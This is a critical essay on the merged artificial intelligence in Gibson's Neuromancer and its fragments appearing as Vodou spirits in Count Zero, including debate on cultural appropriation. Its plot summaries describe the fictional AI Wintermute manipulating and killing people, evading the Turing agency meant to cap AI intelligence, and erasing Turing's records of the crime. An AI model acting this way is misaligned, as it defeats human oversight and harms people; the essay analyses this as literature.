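# The merged superintelligence in William Gibson's Count Zero and Mona Lisa Overdrive

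## The merged machine at the end of Neuromancer (1984)

The merged mind is a fictional artificial intelligence in the Sprawl trilogy, three science-fiction novels by the American-born writer William Gibson. The trilogy is named after its main setting, a city that runs from Boston to Atlanta. In *Neuromancer* (1984), two machines, Wintermute and Neuromancer, fuse into a single intelligence that claims to span the world's entire computer network. *Count Zero* (1986) is set about seven years later, and *Mona Lisa Overdrive* (1988) about eight years after that. By the time of *Count Zero*, the merged mind has broken into parts, some of which deal with people as spirits of Haitian Vodou.

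Gibson did not plan a trilogy. He wrote *Neuromancer* without a firm outline and without knowing at first how it would end, and he added its last sentence, in which the hero never sees the heroine again, to stop himself from writing a sequel. So Gibson was not setting up later books when he wrote the conversation near the end in which the merged mind describes itself. The merged mind speaks fewer than eighty words in that conversation, and most of what people say about this machine, that it is godlike or that it has no interest in human beings, is based on those words.

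Two terms from outside the novels help in reading them. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which such machines improve themselves, or build their own successors, so fast that people can no longer foresee or control what follows. This term came into wide use only after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge published an essay on it in 1993, nine years after *Neuromancer*.

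### The matrix and the Tessier-Ashpools

The hero, Case, steals data for richer thieves. He works in the matrix, or cyberspace, a visual space that people enter by putting electrodes to their foreheads and switching on a console called a deck. The voice-over of a children's programme, which Case catches while changing channels, calls the matrix a "consensual hallucination" that billions of people share every day, and a picture of "data abstracted from the banks of every computer in the human system". From inside, a power authority looks like a stepped scarlet pyramid, a bank like a set of green cubes, and military systems like distant spiral arms. Owners guard their data with ice, defensive software that at its worst can kill an intruder.

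By this definition the matrix is a shared picture of the computers' contents, distinct from the computers themselves. When a mind later announces that it *is* the matrix, it is unclear whether it means the picture or the computers.

The two machines belong to Tessier-Ashpool S.A., a family that runs itself as a company. The Finn, a dealer in stolen software, tells Case what he once learned about the family. They own nearly all of Freeside, a spindle-shaped resort in orbit, and live shut away at its tip in the Villa Straylight. The firm's shares have not traded on the open market in over a hundred years. The family does a lot of cloning, and its members take turns in cryogenic sleep, so an outsider can hardly tell which generation is in charge.

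Marie-France, who founded the family with her husband Ashpool, refused to be frozen because she thought it a sham immortality that broke a life into a series of short wakings. Case works out what she wanted instead from a single glimpse of the "structure of information" she had left in the family's systems. She had divided the work between two artificial intelligences. Wintermute, with its mainframe in Berne, made decisions and acted on the world outside. Neuromancer, in Rio, was personality and offered a kind of immortality. It could keep a dead person as a running record that goes on talking and remembering without knowing it is a record. Wintermute tells Case that talking to it is like talking to a small part of a man's left brain after surgeons have severed the lobes. It calls the whole, which does not exist yet, a "potential entity".

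Case infers that Marie-France meant the two machines to become one. He reasons that she "must have built something into Wintermute", a compulsion to get free and unite with Neuromancer. She died before the merger. The Finn has heard that she died in a laboratory accident, but Neuromancer, which is better placed to know, says that her husband "choked her off".

### How the two become one

The law forbids Wintermute from merging with Neuromancer. An agency named Turing keeps a register of artificial intelligences and limits how intelligent they may become. The Dixie Flatline, a recording of a dead hacker that works alongside Case, explains to him that nobody trusts these machines and that Turing will wipe any AI that starts finding ways to make itself smarter. The same worry lies behind the term "singularity", which caught on some years later.

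So Wintermute works through people. It assembles a crew, including Case and a hired fighter named Molly, to carry a Chinese military virus through the family's defences and make Marie-France's daughter, 3Jane, speak a password to a jewelled, head-shaped computer terminal. It gives a mad soldier a new personality so that he can serve as its front man, then kills him when he breaks down. Molly says it also killed the child who hid a key for it.

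The AI Neuromancer resists the merger. It traps Case in a simulation of a beach with his dead girlfriend, Linda Lee, and invites him to stay. When he walks away from her, it concedes and tells him, "I die soon, in one sense. As does Wintermute." On this account, both machines end and neither absorbs the other. Case is less sure, because he later thinks that Wintermute has won and, in the same sentence, that it has "become something else".

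3Jane still has to give up the password. Molly has her by the throat, but Case seems to persuade her by shouting that she will end up like her father, tearing things down and building the same walls again. He tells her he has no idea what will happen if Wintermute wins, but it will change something. She says the password. The merged mind's remarks about change a few pages later make Case's argument ironic, though he never comments on this.

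Speaking through the jewelled head, the merged mind first arranges payment for the crew in numbered Swiss accounts and for the Rastafarian space colony that helped them. It also alters Turing's records to remove the evidence of the crime. Finally, it frees Case from the sacs of nerve poison that his employers had planted in his arteries to keep him obedient. According to Molly, it went so deep into his head that it made his brain produce the enzyme that loosened the sacs.

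### The closing conversation

Molly has left a note and gone, and Case is alone in a hotel suite with a flask of vodka when the merged mind appears on the wall screen. It uses the Finn's face, with teeth the size of pillows. Wintermute had always borrowed the looks of people Case knew, while Neuromancer had been rather vain about not needing to, so in this respect the merged mind takes after Wintermute.

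The merged machine tells Case, "I'm not Wintermute now." When he asks what it is, it says it is the matrix. Case laughs and asks where that gets it, and it answers, "Nowhere. Everywhere. I'm the sum total of the works, the whole show."

If the matrix is only the shared picture, the merged mind is claiming to be that picture. If "the works" means the machinery underneath, it is claiming to be every computer in the human system, which is much more. Case has evidence of its enormous reach, since it has got into Turing's memory, the banks and his own skull, but this doesn't show that every computer has become part of one mind. Gibson gives no mechanism either, and Case knows only that the two machines have "meshed somehow".

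Case then asks whether this is what 3Jane's mother wanted, and the machine gives its only flat denial in the exchange: "No. She couldn't imagine what I'd be like." Marie-France had apparently wanted a way for people to go on living without cryogenic suspension, and she built a compulsion to bring it about. The compulsion worked, but the merged machine does not regard itself as the fulfillment of her plan and shows no sign of minding.

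Case then asks the merged mind how things are different, whether it is running the world now, and whether it is God. It replies, "Things aren't different. Things are things." *Hacking the Brainstem*, a critical essay on metaphysics in cyberspace fiction, opens with this moment and treats it as a hacker's meeting with a transcendent being. The essay slightly misquotes Case's questions as "So you God now?" and "You running the show?" and leaves out the machine's reply. In its version, the machine doesn't deny it and answers that it is in touch with beings like itself far out in the galaxy.

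The essay does have a point, because "things aren't different" doesn't deny that the mind is God or that it runs the world. The mind answers only Case's question about what is different and ignores the other two. But the missing line makes the religious reading harder to sustain, because it would be odd for a god's arrival to change nothing, and the mind does nothing to encourage worship.

The merged mind's claim that "things aren't different" is mostly true from Case's point of view. He spends his money on a new pancreas and liver, a new deck and a ticket home. He finds work and a girlfriend, and the scarlet pyramid of the power authority is where it always was. Whatever the merged mind can do, nothing like a singularity follows in these last pages. But Turing exists to prevent exactly this kind of mind, and the mind has just altered Turing's records. Since the mind itmade the largest change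 in the book, it may be brushing Case off more than informing him.

"But what do you do?" Case asks. "You just there?"

"I talk to my own kind."

Case asks whether the mind talks to itself, since it is the whole thing. It replies that there are others and that it has already found one, in a series of transmissions recorded over eight years in the 1970s. Before the merger, it says, there was "nobody to know, nobody to answer". The transmissions came from the Centauri system, whose stars are the Sun's nearest neighbours. Case asks if that is really so, the mind says it is, and the screen goes blank.

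The merged mind says there are others like it but has found only one, in the Centauri system, so "beings" is only half right and "far out in the galaxy" is also wrong. "Talk" is probably inaccurate too. At the speed of light, a message takes more than four years to reach Centauri and a reply takes as long again, and nothing suggests that so much time has passed since the merger. Unless the machine has a faster channel, which it does not mention, it so far has only an old recording that it alone can recognise. The sequels link this contact to the merged mind's later break-up.

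### Extent, awareness, company

The merged mind says outright that it is the whole matrix. It also says there are others of its kind, with more confidence than a set of old recordings seems to justify. It never directly says that it is aware, and that claim rests on its remark that before it existed there was nobody to know. It doesn't say that it is cleverer than human beings either. Readers who call it a superintelligence are judging by what it has done, and its feat with Case's brain chemistry is fair evidence for the label.

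When Case asks the merged machine whether it rules, it does not say yes, and when he asks what it does, it names an activity but no goal. It does not promise to look after anyone, threaten anyone or ask for anything. It treats the crew decently, paying what they were owed and removing the poison. This could be goodwill, but it could equally be a machine settling its debts before turning to something more interesting. Its reason for visiting Case is also unclear. It has no further use for him that he can see, yet it calls on him, tells him a remarkable piece of news and leaves. Case throws a steel star into the blank screen, which flickers feebly with random patterns, and tells it, "I don't need you."

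The book's final scene complicates the idea that the merged mind has simply lost interest in people. On an October night Case is crossing the matrix when he sees three tiny figures at the edge of a vast step of data. One is the boy in whose form Neuromancer used to appear. He has the grey eyes of Peter Riviera, a dead member of the crew, which Neuromancer had told Case he would keep if he was "allowed". Evidently he was allowed, so at least one of the two machines that were supposed to die still appears in its old form. Linda Lee stands with him and waves. The third figure, with his arm across her shoulders, is a copy of Case made without his consent.

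Case hears, nearby, a laugh that is not quite a laugh, like the Dixie Flatline's. Neuromancer had said that the dead man got "his wish and more". The only wish the Flatline had ever expressed to Case was to be erased when the job was done.

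## Haitian Vodou and Gibson's borrowing of it for Count Zero

Seven years after the merger, people who enter the matrix meet beings that go by the names of Haitian spirits. *Count Zero* explains Vodou only in a few short speeches by two Black priests to a white teenager who knows nothing about it. The speeches give a fair account of some parts of the religion but omit others, and much of the critics' disagreement over Gibson's borrowing concerns the omissions.

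### The creator and the loa

Vodou took shape among enslaved Africans in Saint-Domingue, the French colony on the western third of Hispaniola that became Haiti in 1804. According to *What is Vodou?*, a chapter of the Temple University textbook *Zombie Apocalypse*, the colony held more than half a million slaves when the revolution began in 1791, and about two thirds of them came from Africa. West Africans, chiefly the Arada, had laid the religion's foundation with drumming, divination and spirit possession. Captives from the Kongo region added their own practices. Many of them were already Catholic, because Catholicism had reached their homeland by the late fifteenth century. A royal decree of 1685 outlawed African religions in the colony but had little effect.

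The religion that came out of this has no founder, scripture or central authority. Haitians who follow it seldom say that they practise Vodou and are more likely to say that they are Catholics and serve the loa, or spirits. Scholars now usually spell the word lwa.

The loa are subordinate to a single creator, Bondye, also called Gran Mèt, the Great Master. Vodouists hold that he is good and the source of everything, but that he keeps out of human affairs. Most ceremonies acknowledge him, and people who want a more direct connection with him often go to a Catholic church. Otherwise his power reaches the world through the loa. The textbook chapter calls this arrangement "diffused monotheism", a term Bolaji Idowu coined for the Yoruba religion of West Africa. Gibson avoided the common mistake of portraying Vodou as a crowd of gods with nobody over them.

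The loa are almost countless. Haitians pair most of them with Catholic saints, but the loa are nothing like saints in character. Karen McCarthy Brown, a scholar of the religion, calls them "larger than life but not other than life". Each one governs some part of life and displays everything that can happen in it, good and bad, so the loa are not models for people to imitate. Of the two main families, the Rada spirits are gentle and dependable, while the Petwo spirits are hot-tempered and volatile. Many loa have a form in each family.

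Five loa matter for Gibson's books. Legba guards gates and crossroads, and a priest must address him first because he opens the way for the others. Haitians pair him with Saint Peter, who holds the keys of heaven. Danbala is a serpent associated with rainbows, waterfalls and the cycle of life, and he usually accepts only white offerings. Ezili, the counterpart of the Virgin Mary, has more than twenty forms. As Ezili Freda she presides over love and enjoys fine wine, perfume and lace, while as Ezili Dantò she is a fierce mother who likes knives and tobacco. Ogou rules metal and things made from it, such as swords, guns and cars. Baron Samedi rules the cemeteries and is one form of Gede, the loa of death and rebirth.

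### Food, drawings and horses

The loa need food, as people do, and in return for it they protect, heal and advise. In a ceremony called *manje lwa*, participants offer the loa a meal and, once it belongs to the loa, eat some of it themselves to come closer to them. A neglected loa may take offence and make somebody ill. To find out which loa is offended and what it wants, a family consults a priest, who may read playing cards laid out in four rows of four.

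A priest (houngan) or priestess (mambo) draws a vévé, a design representing a particular loa, on the ground in flour and ash. It serves as a focus for calling the loa and as an altar for offerings. Danbala's vévé shows two snakes rising towards the top of a cross. In *Count Zero*, "vévé" also refers to the pattern that a scientist has implanted in the brain of his daughter, Angie Mitchell.

Drums then call the loa, who comes down a post in the middle of the temple and takes over one of the dancers. Vodouists call the dancer the loa's horse and the loa the rider. During the ride, the loa uses the horse's body to dance, scold people, settle their quarrels and tell them things they could not have known. Afterwards the horse is worn out and generally remembers nothing. The congregation wants the loa to come, unlike in the New Testament, where demons possess people to harm them.

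### A magazine lying around

Gibson found his material by chance rather than through study, in a *National Geographic* article on Haitian voodoo by Carole Devillers. In August 1986 he told the critic Larry McCaffery, in *An Interview with William Gibson*, that a copy of the magazine "was lying around" while he was writing *Count Zero*. *Antimancer*, Istvan Csicsery-Ronay's 1995 essay on the novel, gives a slightly different version, in which Gibson had put the article away in a box of scraps and pulled it out during the writing. This version seems to come from an interview that Colin Greenland published in the summer of 1986.

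Gibson made the remark when McCaffery asked whether the images of dancing data in *Neuromancer* showed a familiarity with Eastern mysticism and modern physics. He replied that he got the image from a friend's letter about proteins. Earlier he had compared himself to a man inside a Chinatown dragon, who knows that the splendid beast is made of old newspaper and balsa wood, and he offered the voodoo gods as another example of how makeshift everything looks from the inside.

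Gibson described his method as collage. He took the idea of snipping things out and slapping them down from William Burroughs, the novelist who cut up printed pages and rearranged the pieces. Gibson would then "air-brush them a little to take the edges off". In another printing of the interview McCaffery published, he adds that he does this so that readers can't see the joints. Some of his borrowings have no deeper purpose. He gave the Tessier-Ashpools a famous work by the artist Marcel Duchamp because he liked it and wanted it in the book.

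Vodou may have started as a detail of that kind, but Gibson soon found uses for it. He wanted *Count Zero* to move more slowly than *Neuromancer* so that he could learn to draw characters, and a religion with its own history and language makes the characters stop and explain things. Csicsery-Ronay counts it among the devices that slow the thriller down. Vodou also gave Gibson a way to write about what happened to the merged mind. In Mondo 2000's *High Tech High Life* (1989), a conversation with the psychologist Timothy Leary, he said that the matrix had become a kind of God-consciousness, that it had failed to hold together, and that the cultists who believe they have reached the Vodou pantheon are "in fact dealing with these fragmented elements of this God thing".

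### Two languages at once

The teenager is Bobby Newmark, a beginner who nearly dies on his first attempt at data theft and survives because something in the matrix steps in. Beauvoir and Lucas, houngans from the Projects, want to know what it was. The Projects are high-rise blocks built for the poor, whose Black residents now run a largely self-sufficient community.

Bobby's ideas about religion come from Islam and his mother's Scientology, and Beauvoir is impatient with both comparisons. Vodou, he tells Bobby, is about "getting things done", not salvation or transcendence. There is a God, Gran Met, but he is too big and too far away to care whether Bobby is poor. Beauvoir compares him to the leaders of the Yakuza, the Japanese crime syndicate. If a drug addict kills your sister, you don't camp on the Yakuza's doorstep, because the people at the top have no time for you. You find somebody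 who can handle it, and in Vodou that means the loa. Beauvoir also calls Vodou a structure that lets him and Bobby discuss events they would otherwise have no words for.

Much of Beauvoir's account agrees with the scholarship. Brown describes Vodou as "a religion of survival", and most of a houngan's work for clients has a practical purpose, such as curing an illness or helping along a marriage proposal. But Beauvoir goes too far in dismissing transcendence. The chapter in the Temple textbook describes the ceremonies as a way of meeting God through the loa, and puts healing at the centre. A Haitian houngan would also be unlikely to treat Catholicism as foreign to his practice, since many loa expect their followers at Mass. The only clear trace of Catholicism in the novel is Beauvoir's name for Bobby's rescuer, Vyèj Mirak, the Virgin of Miracles, who is Ezili Freda.

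Lucas gives the second lesson. When he and Beauvoir discuss the loa and their horses, he says, Bobby should pretend they are "talking two languages at once". One is the language of street technology, which Bobby knows. The other uses the same words for other things, and Lucas tells Bobby he doesn't need to understand those meanings. To illustrate the first, Lucas tells him to think of Jackie, a young woman whom Danbala rides, as a deck, and of Danbala as a program, say an icebreaker, which cuts through a system's defences. "Danbala slots into the Jackie deck, Jackie cuts ice," he says.

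Lucas compares Danbala to an icebreaker because Danbala is Jackie's rider. Ogou, with his blades and guns, would suit a burglar's tool better than a serpent of rainbows and waterfalls does, and Lucas has just used Ogou's name as another word for an icebreaker.

Lucas's comparison with a deck and a program fits possession in one respect: the horse does not act on her own account during the ride, just as a deck does nothing until it has a program to run. But a program has a user, who wants the ice broken and decides when to start, whereas in a ceremony the congregation may call, but the loa chooses whom to ride and what to say. Because Lucas leaves out the user, Bobby could conclude that Jackie uses Danbala, that Danbala uses Jackie, or that the priests use them both, and the difference matters greatly to Jackie.

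Bobby asks what cyberspace is if Jackie is a deck and Danbala is a program. "The world," Lucas says. A deck gives a program access to the matrix as a horse gives a loa access to the living, so the matrix corresponds to the world. Bobby grew up thinking of the matrix as a shared picture of data, but Lucas describes it as a place where beings could live.

A reader can accept that something is there without accepting the religious half of this. The Finn, who returns from *Neuromancer*, agrees that the matrix now has ghosts and voices in it, but shrugs: "Oceans had mermaids, all that shit, and we had a sea of silicon". He is sceptical of the stories, which he thinks hackers tell about the matrix as sailors did about the sea, but he still believes that there are things out there.

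### What many spirits allow

When Case asked the merged mind whether it was God, it did not answer. To someone raised with the idea of one almighty God, the machine must be either God, whom people can worship or rebel against, or merely a very good computer. Vodou allows a third possibility, a being far more powerful than any person that still has limits, moods and rivals.

People can also bargain with such a being, whereas the merged mind had asked Case for nothing. Csicsery-Ronay observes that the loa of *Count Zero* take over Wintermute's role, recruiting people and borrowing familiar forms, but that they depend more on others and are more willing to help. In his account, the break-up of the merged mind reopens a gap between people and machines that *Neuromancer* had closed, and the two sides can negotiate across it. His comparison slightly overstates the difference, since Wintermute also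 had to rely on people and offered them things they badly wanted.

The Dutch writer Dirk van Weelden (1996), in *Street Religion and Matrix Magic*, gives the fullest account of why Vodou suits Gibson's machines. He starts with Legba, who in West Africa carries messages among the gods and between gods and people, and calls him "the network god". In Haiti Legba has lost status and appears as a lame old man in rags with a pipe, but he still controls access. Every service begins with a call asking him to remove the barrier so that the speaker may pass, which van Weelden compares to checking a log-in.

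He also argues that Vodou can accommodate new spirits, because it has no sacred text and no closed list of loa. Rites, incantations and vévés change over time, and legendary figures and great houngans can become loa after their deaths. Haitians also put Ogou, a West African spirit of iron, in charge of cars. A houngan who meets an unknown being in the matrix can therefore ask which loa it is, or whether it is a new one, without contradicting his beliefs.

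Van Weelden also relies on the anthropologist Alfred Métraux, who considers it a badly framed question in *Voodoo in Haiti* to ask whether the religion is moral or immoral. The loa have human characters and keep to the moral rules of Haitian society. A good loa cannot approve of a crime, a bad one has to look for help among shady people, and either may reproach its own horse, the person it possesses, for misbehaving. Consequences come in this life, often quickly. This view of the loa gives Gibson a vocabulary for machines that are neither devils nor saviours, and whose conduct people can sometimes predict from experience.

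The parallel is weaker for the supreme god, Bondye, also called Gran Met. In Vodou he remains whole, and the loa draw their power from him but are not pieces of him. Gibson told Leary that his fragments come from a God-like mind that fell apart, so no Great Master is left behind them in the matrix, or at least none that Beauvoir can point to. Beauvoir's remark that Gran Met is too far away to care is true to Vodou and also sounds like a description of the merged mind, but the novel does not connect the two.

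Another critic, John Christie, found a more basic weakness. Everybody in *Count Zero* agrees that the loa make deals. "But why?" he asks, in a passage that Csicsery-Ronay quotes. "What have humans got to exchange with them?" The question did not arise in *Neuromancer*, because Marie-France's compulsion drove Wintermute. Christie argues that once her program is gone, Gibson has to rely on the language of spirits to explain what the machines want, and that this language is inadequate for the purpose.

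In Haitian Vodou, people feed the loa in return for their help. Giving and eating food is central to most ceremonies, and a satisfied loa passes its strength to the people who fed it. In *Count Zero*, Beauvoir tells Bobby a good deal about what the loa can do for people but almost nothing about feeding them. Gibson kept the bargain but left out what the loa receive. He could easily have replaced food with something else, such as attention, computing power or the use of a body.

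One could answer Christie that a nonhuman being's motives ought to be obscure, and that Haitians are often unsure what a loa wants too. But Haitians can try to find out by consulting the cards or asking the loa itself when it next rides someone. Their uncertainty is part of a working relationship with the loa, which the reader of *Count Zero* mostly has to take on trust. *Ghost in the Machine*, an essay on Vodou and the matrix, complains that the reasons the fragments take on the character of loa "are never made clear", though *Mona Lisa Overdrive* does offer one.

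### Solidarity or appropriation

The argument about Gibson's use of Black religion begins with the Rastafarians in *Neuromancer*, who live in an orbital colony and help Case's crew. Samuel Delany, the Black American novelist whose early books were Gibson's favourites at fifteen, attacked Gibson's portrait of them in a 1993 interview with the critic Mark Dery. The colonists have "shrunken hearts" and brittle bones. Wintermute copies their music so well that they cannot tell the difference, and uses it to make them do what it wants, which Delany sums up as getting a white criminal from here to there. When one of them looks into the matrix he sees Babylon, the city of sin, so their beliefs shut them out of the place where power lies. The colony appears to have no women, no more than four of its men ever appear together, and Gibson describes it in no more than three pages.

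Some of this criticism is harsh, because the novel traces the weak hearts and bones to the colony's founders, who lived without gravity for too long. But Delany's main point stands. The Rastafarians add colour to the book and supply a boat, and a machine manipulates them.

Csicsery-Ronay reads *Count Zero* as a point-by-point correction of these faults. The houngans are at home with computers and know more about the matrix than anyone else Bobby meets. Their community is close to the centre of events, and its spirits help to decide them. The novel treats their terms with respect, and Jackie is a woman in the group who takes an active part. The novel even reverses the image of sickly bodies when Bobby notices that under fluorescent light Black people don't look half dead "the way white people did". Delany's interview came seven years after the novel, so Gibson can't have been replying to it.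 If he was correcting anything, he had seen the problem himself. Delany never mentions *Count Zero* in his articles on cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction that Gibson's novels did most to establish, and Csicsery-Ronay finds the silence baffling.

The correction is weakest on women. Csicsery-Ronay contradicts himself about Jackie, counting her as an important agent in his list of repairs but elsewhere in the same essay naming her among the novel's completely passive women, because she is "a horse to be ridden by the loa". Vodou gives some support to seeing her as an agent, since Vodouists consider it an honour to be a horse and the mambo holds authority as the houngan does. Gibson gives Jackie some of that honour but leaves the explaining to the men.

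In a 1993 article on history and virtual worlds, Kathleen Biddick raised the central question of the later debate. As Csicsery-Ronay reports it, she asked whether readers should see Vodou spirits in cyberspace as a gesture of solidarity or as an old colonial habit. On the first reading, West African gods who survived one forced crossing to a new world now cross into another and unsettle the worship of reason there. On the second, the stronger culture takes the healing powers of the weaker for its own use.

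Csicsery-Ronay thinks Gibson meant the first but slid towards the second. The houngans and their loa are generally the good characters, but the novel sentimentalises them. Its grown white men are deceivers, forgers and the very rich, while the rescuers stand for nature, innocence and the vitality of the poor. He concludes that Gibson emptied the Vodou elements of their history, or rather found them already empty in a magazine, and then "re-filled" them with stories about technology and salvation, for which they serve as masks.

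*Count Zero* leaves out Vodou's history of persecution and political use, which was still going on when the book came out in 1986. Haitian law prohibited many of the rites between 1835 and 1987. The French-dominated Catholic hierarchy ran campaigns against them in the 1890s and again in the early 1940s. François Duvalier, the dictator who ruled from 1957 until his death in 1971, dressed and spoke like Gede to frighten his subjects and drew many Vodou priests into his militia. After his son fell from power in 1986, angry crowds killed several of these priests in revenge. In the novel, Beauvoir tells Bobby only that the religion came out of a very poor place long ago.

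Van Weelden objects more specifically that the novel has a holy place planted with the trees that various loa favour, but never shows a temple. Most Vodou in Haiti consists of devotion, the blessing of marriages, houses and babies, and the treatment of illness. Gibson prefers the houngans who "work with both hands", those who also deal in magic and with dangerous spirits, which gives the religion a criminal air that outsiders have long been eager to see in it. Van Weelden explains the distortion, and comes close to excusing it, by arguing that a religion in Gibson's future would keep the parts that help people survive. The loa live in the matrix, where there are no babies to bless, and the people live without a working law or state and all belong to something like a gang.

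He goes further in defending Gibson and finds the community in the Projects the most humane in the trilogy. Its people have lived longest without the law's protection, so they adapt best and keep their dignity when everyone else loses that protection too. He calls their religion an elegant and genuine model of survival. Gibson gave the best-run society in the books to the believers, which is hard to explain if he merely wanted exotic decoration.

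Gibson's borrowing can also be defended from the history of Vodou, which has always borrowed. Enslaved people took saints, prayers and pictures from their owners' church and adapted them for their own use. The critic Lance Olsen calls the result a "spiritual collage", which is close to how Gibson describes his own method. But the comparison is limited, because enslaved people borrowed from owners who could flog them for it, while Gibson borrowed from a magazine about people who would probably never read his book.

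Gibson's remark to Leary gives more reason to criticize his use of Vodou than anything in the novel does. If the cultists are "in fact" dealing with pieces of a computer mind, then they are mistaken about their own religion, and Vodou is just a charming, useful error. Lucas never concedes this. He says that he is using the same words to talk about technology and about other things, and the technical meaning does not rule out the other. A Vodouist who accepts that Ogou can have charge of a car might see no reason why a loa could not ride a program. The novel leaves that possibility open, and on this point it treats the believers with more respect than Gibson did three years later.

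Csicsery-Ronay's charge seems to me half right in its terms: "re-filled" is fair, but "emptied" goes too far.

Gibson keeps the remote creator, the exchange of favours, the gatekeeper and the horse of Haitian Vodou intact, but leaves out the food, the healing, the temple and the three centuries of persecution.

Scholars have since turned to the question of who does the imagining. In the text that contains Delany's interview, Dery coined the word "Afrofuturism" for the ways in which Black writers, artists and musicians treat technology and the future, and it became the name of a field of study. Most of the work it covers is by Black creators, who do not need an outside writer such as Gibson to bring the spirits and the machines together. In *Midnight Robber* (2000), by the Jamaican-born novelist Nalo Hopkinson, people of Caribbean descent have settled another planet, and the artificial intelligence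 that runs each household is called eshu, after a West African relative of Legba. The people who built the machines chose the name, so nobody has to explain it to an outsider.

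## What the loa do in Count Zero (1986)

*Count Zero* tells three stories in alternating chapters, and the loa appear in all three but are never the main characters. Turner is a mercenary who helps valuable employees defect from one company to another. Bobby Newmark is the beginner whom Beauvoir and Lucas teach about Vodou. Marly Krushkhova is a disgraced Paris art dealer hired by Josef Virek, an immensely rich man whose dying body lies in a vat in Stockholm. He wants her to find the maker of some mysterious boxes, who he thinks can free him from the vat. None of the three sees more than part of what the loa are doing, so the reader has to piece it together, and the earliest event is revealed near the end.

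### The bargain with Christopher Mitchell

Christopher Mitchell is the top scientist at Maas Biolabs, which keeps him in a fortress built into an Arizona mesa. Maas owes its position to biosoft, a biological computing material he developed that outperforms silicon. A rival company, Hosaka, hires a team under Turner to get Mitchell out. On the night of the extraction, a light aircraft leaves the mesa and crashes near the landing strip, and Turner finds Mitchell's teenage daughter Angie in the wreck. He flies her out moments before an explosion destroys the site.

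Turner takes Angie Mitchell to his brother Rudy, a technician, who finds growths of an unknown kind in her brain. She says her father put them there because she wasn't smart enough.

Turner works out the truth on a train, from a dossier on Mitchell recorded on biosoft, which he plugs into a socket in his head. The dossier shows that Angie's intelligence had always been well above normal, so her father lied to her about the reason for the operation. It also shows that Mitchell was academically able but never showed the early promise of a genius. Turner concludes that someone, or something, had been feeding Mitchell his breakthroughs, and that in return Mitchell let them use his daughter.

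SuperSummary's *Count Zero*, a chapter-by-chapter study guide, treats this deduction as settled. It is a good deduction, but Mitchell never confirms it. Turner's former partner Conroy, who set up the extraction and was secretly working for Virek, says that Mitchell never meant to leave, and that he saw Angie safely off and then killed himself with a scalpel. Conroy heard this from Virek's spies inside Maas. He has lied to nearly everyone else in the book, but he has no obvious reason to invent this. When Angie later learns that her father is dead, Turner tells her that he died protecting her escape.

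If Turner is right, the loa gave Mitchell knowledge in exchange for Angie. That knowledge made Mitchell's career and gave Maas a monopoly. As part of the exchange, Angie got a vévé in her brain, which lets her enter the matrix without a deck and lets the loa ride her.

### Who saves Bobby?

Bobby's trouble begins when a dealer named Two-a-Day gives him an icebreaker to try. He runs it against a database whose ice nearly kills him. Beauvoir and Lucas later rescue him from the street and explain the spirits to him. Beauvoir admits that he and Lucas had supplied the program without knowing quite what it was. They wanted somebody to test it, and Two-a-Day chose Bobby and told him nothing.

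Beauvoir plays back a recording of the run, in which a white shape moves in and the ice loses its hold. The houngans take the shape to be the Virgin of Miracles, and they tell Bobby that Legba has chosen him. Bobby remembers a girl's voice that seemed puzzled by his predicament and told him that the ice's grip on him was only a trick. When Turner brings Angie, hollow-eyed, into the nightclub where Bobby is hiding, Bobby recognises her as his rescuer and Jackie recognises her as the Virgin. Beauvoir later tells Turner that Angie saved Bobby.

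Bobby's rescue, the kindest act linked to the loa in the novel, may be Angie's doing rather than theirs. The loa made it possible by having the vévé put into her brain, and one of them may have been riding her at the time. But the voice sounds like a curious teenager who has come across a stranger in trouble, perhaps in a dream, and helps him. It doesn't sound like the loa who speak through her elsewhere and give orders.

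### Riding Angie

Turner first meets a loa on a wet service road, after he and Angie have fought off a helicopter. Angie goes into a trance and speaks rapidly in a patois. Then a deep voice says it is the Lord of Roads and wants the girl for its horse, so that it can move among the towns of men. It tells Turner to carry her east to its city and adds that Samedi, the Lord of Graveyards, is riding with them. Angie then collapses.

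Samedi speaks next. He identifies the earlier speaker as Legba and orders Turner to go to New York that night, telling him to "kill for me, hired man". In the city, Angie speaks in the loa's voice again and gives the Madison Avenue address of a shopping tower called Hypermart. Inside, a voice sends Turner up to a club owned by a retired hacker named Jammer, where Bobby and the houngans are sheltering. They would normally shoot a stranger carrying a revolver, but they let Turner in because Jackie, in a trance, has heard from Legba that the Virgin is on her way.

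The loa can evidently follow people in two places and bring them together. They are less impressive as planners, since they send Angie into the club when street gangs paid by Conroy have already surrounded it. Gibson doesn't say whether they didn't know about the siege or thought it worth the risk.

Angie experiences possession much as a loa's horse does in Haiti. After the first ride, she wakes believing she has had a bad dream. But a Haitian horse falls into a trance among people who know what is happening, look after her, and tell her afterwards what the loa said. Angie has no such people around her, only a mercenary in a stolen hovercraft.

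### Jackie and Virek

A laser shot through the club door takes off two of Jammer's fingers, so Bobby has to work the deck for the besieged party. Jackie goes into the matrix with him. The first trip brings him to Jaylene Slide, a hacker in Los Angeles who wants to know who killed her partner in the Arizona explosion. On the second, Bobby is supposed to tell her it was Conroy, but he and Jackie run into an enormous defence system almost at once, and Jackie dies within eight seconds.

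Bobby falls into Virek's private simulation of the Güell Park in Barcelona. Virek's aide Paco, armed with a pistol, explains that Bobby's arrival is an accidental side effect of the operation to seize Angie. Bobby calls for help. A wooden cross appears with a naval tunic hung on it, and a voice speaks from Bobby's mouth: "My name… is Samedi, and you have slain my cousin's horse…" The flowers wither, Paco vanishes and Virek runs. According to the news, Virek died in Stockholm when his life-support system failed.

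Samedi's "cousin" must be Danbala. The word fits Beauvoir's description of the loa as "one big family, with all the virtues, all the vices", which Mazer (2005) quotes at length in *Religion, Spirituality, and Technology in the Sprawl Trilogy*. It is unclear whether Danbala was riding Jackie when she died. Lucas had told Bobby to think of Danbala as an icebreaker, but if Danbala was there, he did not protect her. Over her body, Beauvoir says a Creole phrase that he translates as a sacrifice of oneself, and she had indeed insisted on going. Samedi, though, is offended that somebody has destroyed another loa's horse, and he says nothing about Jackie herself.

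Samedi gives revenge for Jackie as his reason, as a family would, but it can't be his whole motive, because he ordered Turner to New York to kill an unnamed target while she was still alive. The most likely target is Conroy, who is directing the siege from an office on Park Avenue. Turner does bring about his death, by getting a message to Slide, who has an associate blow up the office. Virek was also a danger to the loa, since he wanted to copy his mind into a fragment of the old merged machine. He hoped to "inhabit any number of real bodies", and the loa were already doing something similar with Angie and Jackie. They might have killed him as a threat or as a competitor.

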